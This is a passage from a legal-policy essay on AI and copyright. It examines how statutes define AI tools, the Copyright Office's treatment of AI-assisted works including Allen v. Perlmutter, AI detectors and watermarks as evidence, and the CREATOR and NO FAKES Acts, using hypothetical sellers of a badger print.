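A rule for pictures like Cara's badger should cover the image model but not ordinary tools. The cases below test whether either law's wording would do that.

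A spelling checker may look words up in a list, analyse grammar, or run on a language model that suggests new sentences. A phone camera takes several frames in a fraction of a second, merges them, removes noise and sharpens the result, often with trained neural networks. Most owners never notice this processing. Adobe added content-aware fill to its image editor Photoshop in 2010. If Ben selects a lamppost he wants to remove, the original version searches the rest of his picture for matching patches and copies them into the gap. The fourth case is Cara's image model, and the last is a painter who asks that model for a sketch of a badger and then paints it by hand in oils.

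| Case | EU definition of an AI system | CLEAR Act, "artificial intelligence" | CLEAR Act, "generative AI model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | Too much, unless the checker only looks words up in a list | Too much | About right if it only marks errors, too much if it rewrites |
| Phone camera's automatic processing | Too much where a trained model does the processing | Too much | Unclear, because the phone does produce an image |
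| Original content-aware fill | Unclear | Too much | Probably too much |
| Image model | About right | About right | About right |
| Oil painting from an AI sketch | Too little if the rule covers only what the system itself produced | Too little, for the same reason | Too little, for the same reason |

Content-aware fill shows why the EU column contains an "unclear". The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI, but it excludes classical heuristics, which are practical shortcuts that programmers write by hand. The original fill feature arguably fits both descriptions. Newer editors also offer a generative version that creates new material with an image model, perhaps in the same menu, so Ben's liability could depend on which version he clicked.

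The CLEAR Act's broader term fails for a simpler reason, which is that it covers ordinary software. Proofreading, exposing a photograph and retouching are things that trained people do with their minds, so software that does them counts as "artificial intelligence". If an infringement rule applied only when such software was used, a photographer who worked in the illustrator's style could infringe with a phone but not with a film camera.

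The AI Act uses narrower wording where the broad definition would cause trouble. Article 50 requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial, but exempts systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Congress could borrow that exemption, which would probably cover spelling checkers and phone cameras. But what counts as "standard" editing changes every few years, and applying "substantially" still requires deciding how much the machine did.

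Congress could instead define the tool by what worries artists about it, for example as a system that learned from other people's works and generates new ones. That would leave out the calculator, the word list and the original fill feature, which copies only from the user's own picture. It would still cover a phone camera whose maker trained it on other people's photographs. It might also miss a later system that worked differently, as the definitions in the 1992 Act on digital recorders missed the MP3 player. (The CREATOR Act, a 2026 bill on AI imitation of artists' styles, has its own definition, which the next section examines.)

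No definition of the tool settles whether an AI rule covers the oil painting, because the painter used both an image model and a brush. If the rule covers only a model's direct output, anyone can avoid it by copying the output by hand. A rule for any work that AI helped with would also cover a painter who looked at an AI sketch for a minute and changed everything.

### How much of the work the machine made

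The U.S. Copyright Office already faces this problem when people register works made partly with AI. Its examiners ask which parts a person made and register those parts, without deciding whether the whole work is an AI work.

The U.S. Copyright Office processes about half a million applications a year. An applicant whose work contains more than a trivial (*de minimis*) amount of AI-generated material has to disclaim that material. The same rule applies to anything else the applicant did not create, such as an old engraving in the public domain. In the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers argue that the requirement is not burdensome, because a phrase such as "some preexisting material" satisfies it. Application forms as early as 1909 asked applicants to identify what was new in their work. The Office has registered thousands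 of works made with AI with such disclaimers.

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its reasoning in January 2025, in the second part of its report on AI. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* notes that about half of the more than 10,000 comments in the Office's consultation dealt with copyrightability. According to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect an output only where a human author has "determined sufficient expressive elements". Using AI as an assisting tool does not remove a work's copyright, but purely AI-generated material gets none. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) explains that the Office wants examiners to decide the cases in between on their individual facts. The Office concluded that existing law was adequate for this and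 that legislation could do little to make it clearer.

### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Jason Allen's lawsuit tests that practice. He entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Midjourney returned four images each time. Allen chose one, asked for variations, and picked the version he liked best. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with Gigapixel AI.

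The Copyright Office was willing to register what Allen had added in Photoshop if he disclaimed the Midjourney image underneath. He refused because he wanted to register the whole picture, and the Office rejected his application and two requests to reconsider. He sued in September 2024.

Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compares his use of AI to other people's use of cameras and phones. Photographers get copyright even when chance helps make the picture, and he argues that the Copyright Office holds only AI users to a standard of precise control. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his motion's statement that the picture "literally won a state art competition".

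The government answers that Allen gave Midjourney ideas and that the system made the expressive choices, starting from random noise. It relies on cases about people who commission work. One court held that a builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan was not an author of the finished drawings. Another held that a man who directed a printing firm in specific detail to combine maps could be an author, because the printer only transcribed his choices.

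Allen is right that chance does not defeat a photographer's copyright, and a sports photographer may also take 600 frames to get one good picture. But the commissioning cases are closer to what he did, because a prompt is a description that somebody or something else has to turn into a picture. Those cases also help with the oil painting. Under the builder's case, a person who paints from a rough AI sketch is the author of the painting, because the sketch supplied only an idea. If the painter traced the sketch line by line, the printing case suggests that the painter is not the author.

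The U.S. Copyright Office describes its approach as "technology-neutral", which is fair in that the disclaimer rule is the same for an AI image and an old engraving. Critics say that in practice any AI involvement in the expressive elements defeats registration, whatever choices the person made. IP & Media Law Updates suggests that a newer case may test this criticism better. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had AI software render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, and Sahni's company sued in May 2026. What he should disclaim is unclear, since the photograph is his and he chose the style.

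The Colorado court has had all the arguments in Allen's case since early 2026. McBrayer, a law firm, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) treated the case as undecided in July, and Law360's *Mealey's Copyright*, which covers copyright news from September to early November, includes no decision. The D.C. appeals court left the same question open when it ruled against Stephen Thaler in 2025, because Thaler had claimed no human contribution.

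### Why the Office's method is hard to borrow

The Office can divide a picture into parts because it is deciding what an applicant owns. Allen could have owned the retouching without owning the image beneath it. Liability for infringement cannot be divided in that way, since the badger either infringes the illustrator's rights or does not. A court could divide some of the money, because under US law an owner who claims an infringer's profits can recover only the part that came from the infringement. But Cara earned nothing from the one picture she made for a village festival, so she would care far more about statutory damages.

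The consequences of a mistake also differ. An artist who loses a dispute with the Copyright Office goes without a certificate but still has copyright in the parts the artist made, while one who misjudges an infringement threshold has broken the law.

A numerical threshold measures the wrong thing, although it looks more precise. A phone camera's AI software alters every pixel of a photograph, so a threshold based on area would treat the photograph as entirely AI-made. The same threshold would find no AI work in an oil painting copied from an AI sketch. Words are easier to count, and the 25 per cent cut-off in the 2026 study of self-published novels is reasonable for tracking a market. As a legal test, however, it would excuse a writer who took the plot, the characters and every scene from a chatbot but wrote the sentences personally.

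Image-enlarging software is an even harder case. A program such as Gigapixel AI adds fine detail that was not in the smaller image, perhaps across the whole picture, without changing what the picture shows. The Office left Gigapixel out of its final decision on Allen's picture. A court applying an infringement threshold could not always do the same, because the added detail might be what takes a picture past the threshold.

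Defenders of an AI rule can reply that vagueness alone should not disqualify it, because much of copyright law is vague. Nobody can state exactly when similarity becomes substantial or how to weigh the four fair use factors. The Supreme Court requires only a "minimal degree of creativity" for originality and has never defined the minimum. Judges decide such cases one at a time, and after enough decisions lawyers can usually advise a client.

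The reply shows that vagueness alone does not make a threshold unworkable, but it is less persuasive about this one. Substantial similarity is vague about how much of the owner's expression somebody took, and taking more is worse for the owner. The proportion of a picture that a machine made is not connected to the owner's loss in this way. Two badger pictures in the same style compete equally with the illustrator, even if AI made 20 per cent of one and 80 per cent of the other. The threshold would also be added to a vague test for similarity of style, so Cara would have to guess about both.

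### Who would have to prove it

If copyright owners had to prove AI use, as they already have to prove copying, the illustrator would have to show that Cara used AI, even though Cara knows how she made the picture and the illustrator does not.

Allen's case shows how hard that can be even for a specialised agency. His application to the U.S. Copyright Office did not mention AI, and the Office found out because the picture had attracted national media coverage. When the examiner asked for the prompts, Allen described their general type but would not disclose them. Reed Smith's *How to navigate the distinction between AI-generated material and AI-assistive use* reports that he cited confidentiality. A court has stronger powers and can order a defendant to hand over prompts, account records and working files. But the illustrator can get such an order only after filing a complaint with enough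 facts to survive a motion to dismiss, and a badger that looks like her work could equally have been made by a skilled human imitator.

Congress could instead make the defendant prove that AI wasn't used. That would help against Cara, but it would hurt Ana, who would have to show that she drew her badger with a pencil and might have thrown away her rough sketches. Every human artist who works in a popular style would need to keep drafts in case a better-known artist sued.

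Under one compromise, once the copyright owner made a preliminary showing that AI was used, the defendant would have to produce drafts or explain their absence. Many cases would depend on what counts as a preliminary showing, and owners would be tempted to rely on AI detectors.

### Detectors and base rates

An AI detector is a program trained on many examples of human and machine work to tell them apart. It gives each item a score, and whoever runs it chooses how high a score must be to flag the item as AI work. A lower cut-off catches more AI work but also wrongly flags more human work.

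Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. It examines 1,000 images, of which people made 800 by hand and 200 with AI. It catches 180 of the AI images and misses 20. It also flags 40 of the 800 human images, so 40 of the 220 accused pictures, or about 18 per cent, are innocent. The general formula is

*share of flagged images made with AI* = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

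where *p* is the share of all the images that people made with AI, *s* is the proportion of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the proportion of human images it flags by mistake. The result depends heavily on *p*:

| AI images among 1,000 | AI images caught | Human images flagged | Share of the accused who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 48 | 57% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

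US civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If 200 of the 1,000 images came from AI, a flagged picture is 82 per cent likely to be one of them, so on arithmetic alone the owner has met the standard. If only 40 did, a flag from the same detector does not meet it. The break-even point is about 53 in 1,000. A court would therefore need to know how common AI images are among pictures of the kind in dispute. Nobody knows that for pictures of badgers in one illustrator's style, which would also include work by her human students and admirers.

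A detector's error rates depend on how the user made the work. In the 2025 experiment on imitating acclaimed authors, fine-tuning a model on one author's work cut the share of its output that a leading detector caught from 97 per cent to 3 per cent. Suppose 200 of 1,000 manuscripts came from fine-tuned models and the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other 800. It would flag 6 machine-written manuscripts and 8 human-written ones.

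Those figures are for text, and image detectors may fail differently. But a rule against imitating an artist would be aimed at models tuned to copy that artist's style, and a detector trained on typical AI output is least suited to recognizing their images. Training the detector on such imitations might make things worse, because it could then start to flag the artist's own drawings.

Detectors are more useful for estimating how many works are AI-generated than for proving that a particular work is. A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can correct an estimate of how many AI novels are on sale, even though the detector misclassifies some books. The correction doesn't reveal which books were misclassified, so a defendant could still be wrongly accused.

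### Watermarks and provenance records

A developer can watermark an AI model's output by hiding a pattern in it that people cannot see but a program with the right key can find. In one method for text, the key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key, and the model favours words from one half. A person who doesn't know the key will pick about 100 favoured words in a 200-word passage, with a standard deviation of about 7 (√(200 × ½ × ½)). A passage with 140 is almost six standard deviations above the average, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in ten million.

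Watermark tests very rarely lead to false accusations, but they can detect only the output of models whose developers add a watermark. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can usually leave the watermark out or switch it off. Asking a second model to paraphrase a watermarked text can also weaken the pattern until the test no longer detects it. Image watermarks can be attacked in similar ways, such as by adding noise or having another model redraw the picture slightly.

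A court also cannot determine from a watermark how much the machine did. If a novelist asked a chatbot to correct the commas in a chapter she had written, the corrected copy might carry the watermark, because the chatbot produced every word of that copy.

A provenance record states which device or software made a file and what edits followed. The camera or editing program attaches the record to the file, computes a short fingerprint of the picture and signs it with a secret key, so that anyone can check whether the picture or the record has changed since. A photographer whose camera signs its files can show where a picture came from.

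A screenshot of the picture is a new file without the record, and many websites strip such data from uploads, so a missing record proves nothing. The record also starts too late to help Ana. If she scans her drawing, the record shows that a scanner read a sheet of paper on a certain day, but not whether she invented the badger or traced it from a screen.

### The incentive to hide AI use

Liability for AI use would also make the evidence worse by discouraging sellers from disclosing it. The stock-image marketplace described earlier relied on sellers to label AI images. Today, a seller who does so may lose some buyers. Under an AI-specific infringement rule, the label would also be an admission that could be used against the seller in a lawsuit.

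The Copyright Office relies on applicants to disclose what AI contributed, and their disclaimers go into a public record. An applicant who disclaims an AI-generated background now gives up only a claim that the law would not have recognised anyway. If AI use could turn a lawful imitation into an infringement, plaintiffs could search the register for possible defendants, and fewer applicants would disclose their AI use truthfully.

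Developers would also be affected, because a company that reliably watermarked its images would make its customers the easiest to sue, while users of an unmarked model would be hard to catch. Congress could make watermarks compulsory, but it would have trouble enforcing that requirement against models already published abroad.

Some people would avoid the rule without lying. A company that wanted posters in the illustrator's style could generate a hundred pictures of badgers, choose the best and pay someone like Ana to redraw it in pencil. Cara, with one poster and no budget, would be less likely to think of this.

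The ordinary infringement test gives people less reason to hide that they used AI. Cara could delete her prompt and strip every watermark from her festival fox, but a judge could still compare the notched ear and the checked lid in her picture with those in the book.

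## The CREATOR Act, a bill on AI imitation of artists' styles

On June 2, 2026, Representatives Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, and Yvette Clarke and Valerie Foushee, both Democrats, introduced the *CREATOR Act* (2026), H.R. 9112. The bill would give visual artists the exclusive right to authorise the sale or public distribution of a "stylistic impersonation", roughly a picture that someone generated with AI to imitate a particular artist. Under the bill, the illustrator could sue over Cara's AI badger but not over Ana's pencil drawing.

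The bill describes the new right as distinct from copyright, so a court would still apply the same infringement test when comparing Cara's festival fox with the picture book. The new right would cover style, which the Copyright Office declined in 2024 to recommend protecting.

### From Adobe's proposal to the bill

In July 2023 Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal anti-impersonation right, or "FAIR Act". According to Rothman (2023), in *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI*, Adobe wanted artists to be able to sue people who were "intentionally and commercially impersonating their work through AI tools". It also wanted statutory damages, so that artists would not have to prove their financial losses. At the same hearing the illustrator Karla Ortiz, known for her work on Marvel films, complained that people used her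 name as a prompt to get pictures they could use instead of hiring her.

Like Adobe's proposal, H.R. 9112 emphasizes intent and provides statutory damages. Adobe's 2023 testimony presented the right partly as an answer to the unfairness of training a model on an artist's work and then displacing the artist with its outputs. The bill drops that rationale and bars any suit that rests only on how a developer trained its model.

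Rao, who has since left Adobe, proposed a variant in April 2026. Rao's *AI and Copyright* adds a new category alongside substantial similarity, "copy-similar", for works that trade on an artist's look and feel. The artist would have to prove that the developer trained the AI on the artist's works and that the user meant to pass the result off as derived from the artist. A jury would then decide whether the work was an attempt at passing off or something original. Someone could generate a Taylor Swift song for fun and owe nothing, but would have to pay if they sold millions of copies.

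Rao's version covers music and writing as well as pictures. A general image model has probably trained on pictures by any artist famous enough to be worth imitating, so the training requirement is less strict than it sounds, and liability would depend mostly on intent. Rao would also make AI developers strictly liable for outputs that are substantially similar to a copyrighted work. The House bill is much more lenient toward developers.

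### What counts as a stylistic impersonation

The bill's definition of an AI system covers software that works out from its input how to produce "visual expressive content" and has some autonomy beyond "purely deterministic rule-based automation". It resembles the EU's definition, but the limit to visual content excludes calculators and spelling checkers.

The autonomy phrase in the definition is awkward. An image model normally starts from random noise, but it will produce almost exactly the same picture every time if the starting noise, prompt and settings are fixed. The model is then deterministic, although nobody wrote the rules it follows. A traditional art program that scatters leaves at random follows rules that a person wrote, but its results vary. A court would probably adopt the sensible reading, which is that the definition excludes software if people wrote all its rules, but the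 wording does not quite state this.

A phone camera might also count as an AI system, because trained networks help make its pictures. This matters less here than it would in a general infringement rule, because the bill covers a picture only if somebody configured, prompted, marketed or otherwise designed *the AI system* to emulate an artist. A photographer who uses an ordinary phone to imitate a famous colleague's lighting has not directed the phone's software to emulate that colleague.

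A person must have generated the picture "in whole or in material part" with the AI system. "Material" means significant in relation to the whole work and more than incidental. The bill sets no percentage, which avoids false precision but leaves a judge to decide how much is significant.

The bill covers only imitation of an artist's "distinctive visual characteristics", which are identifiable elements that, taken together, appear consistently in the artist's published works and that the public associates with the artist. The illustrator would have to show that her ink line, soft colours and slanting rain recur from book to book, and that people connect the combination with her. An artist who changes style every few years might fail this test, and so might one whom few people know.

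The picture must also be likely either to mislead "a reasonable viewer" about who made, sponsored or approved it, or to "affect the commercial market" for the artist's work. The first test resembles ordinary trademark law, and a clear label would often defeat a claim based on it. The second doesn't require deception. Van Duyne's press release refers to people who "fake an artist's identity", but a seller who labels every badger as AI work and names the real illustrator as somebody else could still be liable if buyers choose the cheaper picture.

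The market test also uses the word "affect" instead of "harm" and sets no minimum effect. One $20 print has almost no effect on the market. But if a judge considered what would happen if many people did the same, as courts do under fair use, nearly every successful imitation would meet the test.

The bill covers only fixed or static images, such as paintings, photographs and graphic designs. It excludes films, other audiovisual works and sound recordings. It also does not protect writers, although the best experimental evidence on AI imitation of individual style concerns novelists. If Cara made a two-second animation of her badger pedalling, it would probably be an audiovisual work and fall outside the bill.

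### Four sellers of the same badger

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev each open an online shop and sell $20 prints of a badger on a bicycle. The four pictures look nearly the same, and all have the illustrator's ink line, soft colours and slanting rain.

Ana paints by hand with the picture book open beside her. Cara names the illustrator in a prompt. Dev's prompt describes the ink line, the colours and the rain but does not mention the illustrator. Ben names the illustrator in a prompt, prints the resulting image and paints his own version from it.

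| Seller | Did AI make a material part? | Did the seller target the illustrator? | Likely result under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, by hand | No | Yes | Not liable |
| Cara, prompt with the name | Yes | Yes | Liable if the print misleads buyers or affects the illustrator's market |
| Dev, prompt without the name | Yes | Depends on what he had in mind | Unclear |
| Ben, repainted AI draft | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

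Ana is not liable, however deliberately she copies the illustrator's style. If she let buyers believe the illustrator had painted the badger, existing unfair competition law might apply, but H.R. 9112 would not.

Cara's case is the kind the drafters had in mind. The bill accepts an express reference to the artist in a prompt as evidence of intentional design. It also requires that she knew, or deliberately avoided confirming, that her print "met the definition of stylistic impersonation". That could mean knowing the facts, or knowing that the facts added up to a violation. On the second reading, Cara could argue that she never expected one badger print to affect anyone's market.

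The bill's definitions support different answers in Dev's case. The bill requires a "specifically identified" artist, which seems to mean an artist identified by name. But its definition of that phrase also covers an artist when a prompt refers to "one or more" of the artist's distinctive characteristics, so "slanting rain" might be enough to identify the illustrator. Elsewhere, the bill defines those characteristics as elements taken together, which suggests that one element alone should not be enough.

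Two versions of Dev could type exactly the same words. One owns the book and wants a cheap substitute for it, while the other has never seen it and likes pictures of rain. Only the first has targeted the illustrator, but the two prints may be identical. To tell the two cases apart, the illustrator would need evidence such as earlier prompts, messages or a shop listing that mentions her.

Ben painted the print by hand, so a court could say that he, not the model, made it. But the composition came from the model, and composition may well be a "material part" of a picture. The bill protects "independent human authorship", which describes Ben's work poorly because he worked from an AI image and set out to imitate the illustrator from the start. He would probably be liable if he traced the image, but probably not if he used it as a loose sketch.

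Ana and Cara differ only in the tool they used, since both set out to imitate the illustrator and succeeded. The two Devs differ only in intent. Neither difference would matter for direct copyright infringement. The bill is therefore still open to the objection that it treats identical pictures differently, but it limits the unequal treatment to people who meant to imitate someone. That is an improvement on a rule that would cover every AI picture in a similar style.

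It also gives sellers a reason to be less open, because naming the illustrator in a prompt or advertising a print as "in the style of" her is evidence against them, while carefully describing her style without naming her is much safer. A user could upload one of her drawings and ask for a badger that matches it. The bill seems to cover this because it mentions references to an artist's "work" in prompts, but its separate definition of an identified artist does not mention works.

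The bill does not specify who must prove AI use, so the illustrator, as the plaintiff, would bear that burden and face the difficulties described in the previous section.

### Developers, websites and damages

The provider of a general-purpose AI system is liable only if it both configured the system to impersonate a specific artist and expressly marketed it as able to do so. It is not liable merely because the system can imitate the illustrator, or because a user independently decides to use it that way. A company that knew Cara was typing the illustrator's name would still be protected, though some press accounts suggest otherwise. For example, *Congress wants artists to own their aesthetic* (Mak, 2026) says that artists could sue AI platforms that "knowingly allow" imitation.

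A model fine-tuned on one artist is not general-purpose under the bill, but its developer is still liable only for "expressly marketing" it "for commercial distribution". The Reddit user who imitated Hollie Mengert might not be liable if he charged nothing for his model, although it is about the clearest case of AI imitating one person's style. People who published the model's pictures could still be liable.

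Adobe's own example may also fall outside the bill. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* describes how an AI platform approached Fabiola Lara, a Philadelphia illustrator, with AI images that imitated her work, to show off its technology. If the platform sent the images only to her, it did not distribute them to the public. Sending them might count as marketing its system, but Lara would also have to show that the platform had configured the system to impersonate her or another artist.

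One clause could also help AI companies in copyright suits. It provides that a system's mere capacity to produce an artist's characteristics creates no inference that the developer trained it on the artist's works. Copyright owners often rely on revealing similarities in outputs to prove such training. Another clause preserves copyright law, so a judge might confine the rule to suits under the CREATOR Act, but defendants in copyright suits would still cite it.

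Websites that host users' pictures avoid liability if they promptly remove a picture after a valid notice and have a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts. The sender of a notice must identify the artist and the picture and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, but does not have to claim that anyone used AI. So Ana's hand-painted badger could be removed from her shop because the illustrator's publisher assumed it was machine-made. Ana could swear under penalty of perjury that this was a mistake, and the website could then restore the picture after 10 to 14 business days. Anyone who knowingly makes a misrepresentation is liable for at least $5,000 each time.

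The artist may choose either actual losses plus the seller's profits, or statutory damages for each work. Statutory damages are $10,000 to $100,000 for a "commercial actor" who acted intentionally, and $50,000 to $150,000 for willful violations that involve intentional targeting and commercial exploitation. The two categories overlap almost completely, because every violation of the bill requires intent.

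Copyright's ordinary minimum for infringing a registered work is $750, so under the bill Cara could owe more than 13 times as much for imitating the illustrator's style as for copying one of her drawings. If Cara sold prints of 20 different badgers, the minimum would be $200,000, or $1 million in the higher range. An artist would not need to register anything to claim this money, but the bill does not let a winning artist recover legal fees, so a poor illustrator may not be able to afford to sue.

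An illustrator could also lose control of the right. The bill lets an artist assign it by written agreement, so a publisher could ask for it in a standard contract. Only the publisher could then authorise AI pictures in her style, and on a literal reading of the bill, she would need its permission to sell AI pictures that imitate her own work. Rothman warned in 2023 that a transferable right in a person's identity can leave that person worse off.

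### Supporters and critics

The Office of Rep. Beth Van Duyne published statements of support from Adobe, the Business Software Alliance and the Graphic Artists Guild. The PLUS Coalition, which works on image licensing, praised the sponsors. Its president is Jeffrey Sedlik, the photographer who lost his copyright suit against Kat Von D over the Miles Davis tattoo. Van Duyne told Axios that technology platforms were largely supportive too, because they preferred one federal rule to many state ones (*Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*). The bill also protects platforms well, which helps explain their support. That does not make it a bad bill, but it suggests that individual users like Cara would carry most of the liability.

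When asked whether artists should have to register their styles, Van Duyne replied that the bill relied on an "ordinary observer test", meaning that an ordinary person could tell when someone had imitated an artist. The bill contains no such test. It mentions a "reasonable viewer" only for deciding whether a picture misleads people about its source. Clarke thought an independent arbitrator should evaluate artists' claims, but the bill does not provide for one.

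Critics have focused on the meaning of style. In *New Law Would Give Artists Sweeping Protections Against AI Stealing Their Work*, Landymore quotes Mark Lee, an intellectual property lawyer who thinks the bill would be too ambiguous to enforce. James Grimmelmann of Cornell points out that some elements of a style belong to a whole genre and others identify a single artist. The bill recognises this distinction by excluding genres, artistic movements and commonly used styles, but it leaves courts to decide where they end. One clause excludes only methods that are "not publicly associated" with an artist, which might let a famous artist claim a method such as drip painting.

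Landymore also worries that a company like Disney could claim almost anything as its style. The bill makes that harder than Landymore suggests, because it requires an artist to be a human being. A film studio would have no right of its own in its house style, though it could buy the rights of the people who draw for it. This requirement would also weaken a claim over the "Ghibli" pictures that spread in 2025, since the public associates that look with a studio as well as with any one person.

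The art lawyer Irina Tarsis supports the bill and thinks courts should focus on the defendant's intent, but she asks how anyone would police a style. Conway (2026), in *Will the CREATOR Act protect artists from AI theft?*, concludes that famous artists stand to gain more than obscure ones, which seems right because the bill's definition requires public association.

Grimmelmann's more serious objection is that the bill has no fair use exception. Someone who uses an artist's style to make something new could be liable. The bill does exclude scholarship, news reporting, commentary and some parody and satire, but the satire must comment on the artist or the artist's style. A satirist who uses AI to mock a politician in the style of a children's illustrator would therefore have to rely on the vaguer exclusion for commentary. Under another clause, nothing in the bill restricts speech the First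 Amendment protects, but the clause doesn't specify which speech that is.

A fan who posts AI pictures in a favourite artist's style could be liable under the bill if the pictures affected the artist's market, although Adobe states that the bill does not restrict fan work. No exclusion mentions fan work, and the bill defines public distribution to include posting a picture online "whether for sale or otherwise". The statutory damages seem to apply only to commercial activity, so the fan would mainly risk an order to stop.

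### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has made more progress on a bill about people's voices and faces. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4591, covers a "digital replica", which it defines as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The definition applies only if the person did not actually perform or appear in the work, or if someone materially altered the character of their performance or appearance.

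The definition does not mention AI and covers even a face that a visual effects artist built by hand on a computer, so nobody has to decide whether the software inferred anything. It still depends partly on the tool, because a human impressionist's performance is not computer-generated. For sound recordings, that distinction would end the equal treatment of machines and people under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act. A human soundalike would still be lawful under both statutes, but a company that generated the same voice would need the original singer's permission.

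| | CREATOR Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | An artist's visual style, against still images | Anyone's voice and visual likeness |
| Tool | An AI system | Any computer |
| What the imitation must do | Mislead viewers or affect the artist's market | Look or sound highly realistic and identifiable |
| Does an "AI-generated" label help? | Only against the claim that viewers were misled | No |
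| Can a living person sell the right outright? | Yes | No, and a licence generally lasts at most 10 years |
| Minimum statutory damages | $10,000 per work for a commercial seller | $5,000 per work for an individual |

A replica is easier to define than a style. A singer either performed on a recording or did not, and listeners can usually tell whose voice it is meant to be. There is no comparable fact to show whether a picture of a badger is in the style of an illustrator who has never drawn one.

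The difficulty with the NO FAKES Act is its possible effect on speech. The bill exempts news, documentaries, and "bona fide" commentary, satire and parody consistent with the public interest. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation on June 17, 2026, the day before the Senate Judiciary Committee voted, Mullin (2026) argued in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would still make it easier to suppress lawful speech. The committee approved it unanimously by voice vote (Holland & Knight, 2026), but the Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns (Cogent Strategies, *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, 2026). The Democrat Alex Padilla raised concerns about the burdens on digital platforms.

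Some complaints about the NO FAKES Act concern earlier versions of the bill. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), the current version is the fourth in about three years, after a 2023 draft and bills in 2024 and 2025. The office of Rep. Salazar, a House sponsor, answers the speech concerns by pointing to new safeguards in the 2026 text, including exemptions for libraries and archives and a counter-notice process for people whose posts a website has removed. The objection that users have no such process is therefore out of date.

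The new process is harder on the user than on the right holder, though. A right holder can demand removal with an electronic signature and a statement of good-faith belief. A user who objects must sign on paper before a notary, swear under penalty of perjury, consent to be sued and explain which exclusion applies. Even then, the website may choose not to restore the post. An anonymous satirist would probably give up. The bill does set a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice, which should deter some abuse.

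Mullin's objection still applies to the current text. The committee's amendments changed how the bill treats material that players create inside video games, along with many smaller points, but barely changed the exclusions for satire and commentary. The definition of a replica also opens with the same words as the 2025 version, so older criticism of its breadth remains relevant.

Cruz voted for the bill in committee but stopped it on the Senate floor. On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz objected, asking whether the bill might reach satire from *The Onion* or the AI images that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill was aimed at online scams and did not threaten free speech. Senator Chris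 Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". *The Onion* would have a good defence under the satire exclusion, but it would have to persuade a judge that each joke was "bona fide" and served the public interest.

States have acted before Congress. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, including simulations of it, however they are made. It can therefore apply to human imitators as well as software. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result for advertising in 1988, when it let Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial in which one of her former backing singers imitated her. The NO FAKES Act would override some state claims about replicas but not those that existed on January 2, 2025, so the ELVIS Act would survive.

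### When this Congress ends

Any bill that the 119th Congress has not passed lapses when that Congress ends on January 3, 2027. LegiScan's *CREATOR Act* (2026) recorded no action after the bill was introduced and referred to the House Judiciary Committee on the same day, and the bill seems not to have advanced since. The NO FAKES Act would also lapse if not passed by then. It was still waiting for a Senate vote on November 21, when Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, urged Congress to pass it, as Galindo (2026) reported in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*.

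Sponsors can reintroduce either bill in the new Congress, where it would get a new number and start again in committee. The NO FAKES Act has already been reintroduced, and it gained its counter-notice rules in the process. A second CREATOR Act could fix several problems with small changes, such as requiring takedown notices to allege AI use and stating whether a description without a name identifies an artist. Ben's repainted badger would be harder to deal with, because excluding repainted drafts would give every commercial imitator an easy way to avoid liability, while including them would make painters liable for pictures they painted themselves.

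## Rules on training and developers that leave the infringement test alone

Most lawmaking on AI and copyright concerns the companies that develop AI systems and hardly affects users like Cara. Some countries excuse the copying that developers do in training. The EU makes AI companies disclose what they trained on, at least in outline, and there are proposals in Europe, India and the United States to make them pay for it. Under these rules, no court has to decide whether a picture counts as an AI picture, so Ben's repainted badger causes no difficulty. But the drafters still had to define the copying or the companies covered, which brings back some of the definition problem.

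### Exceptions defined by the purpose of the copying

The EU adopted its current copyright directive in 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. The directive, as quoted by Szpunar, defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. One exception to copyright allows research organisations and cultural institutions to mine works. The other, Article 4, allows anyone to do so, including companies, but only if they have lawful access to the works and the owners have not reserved the right to mine them. Owners who publish online must reserve that right in a suitable way, for example with a file that lists the pages web crawlers should not visit.

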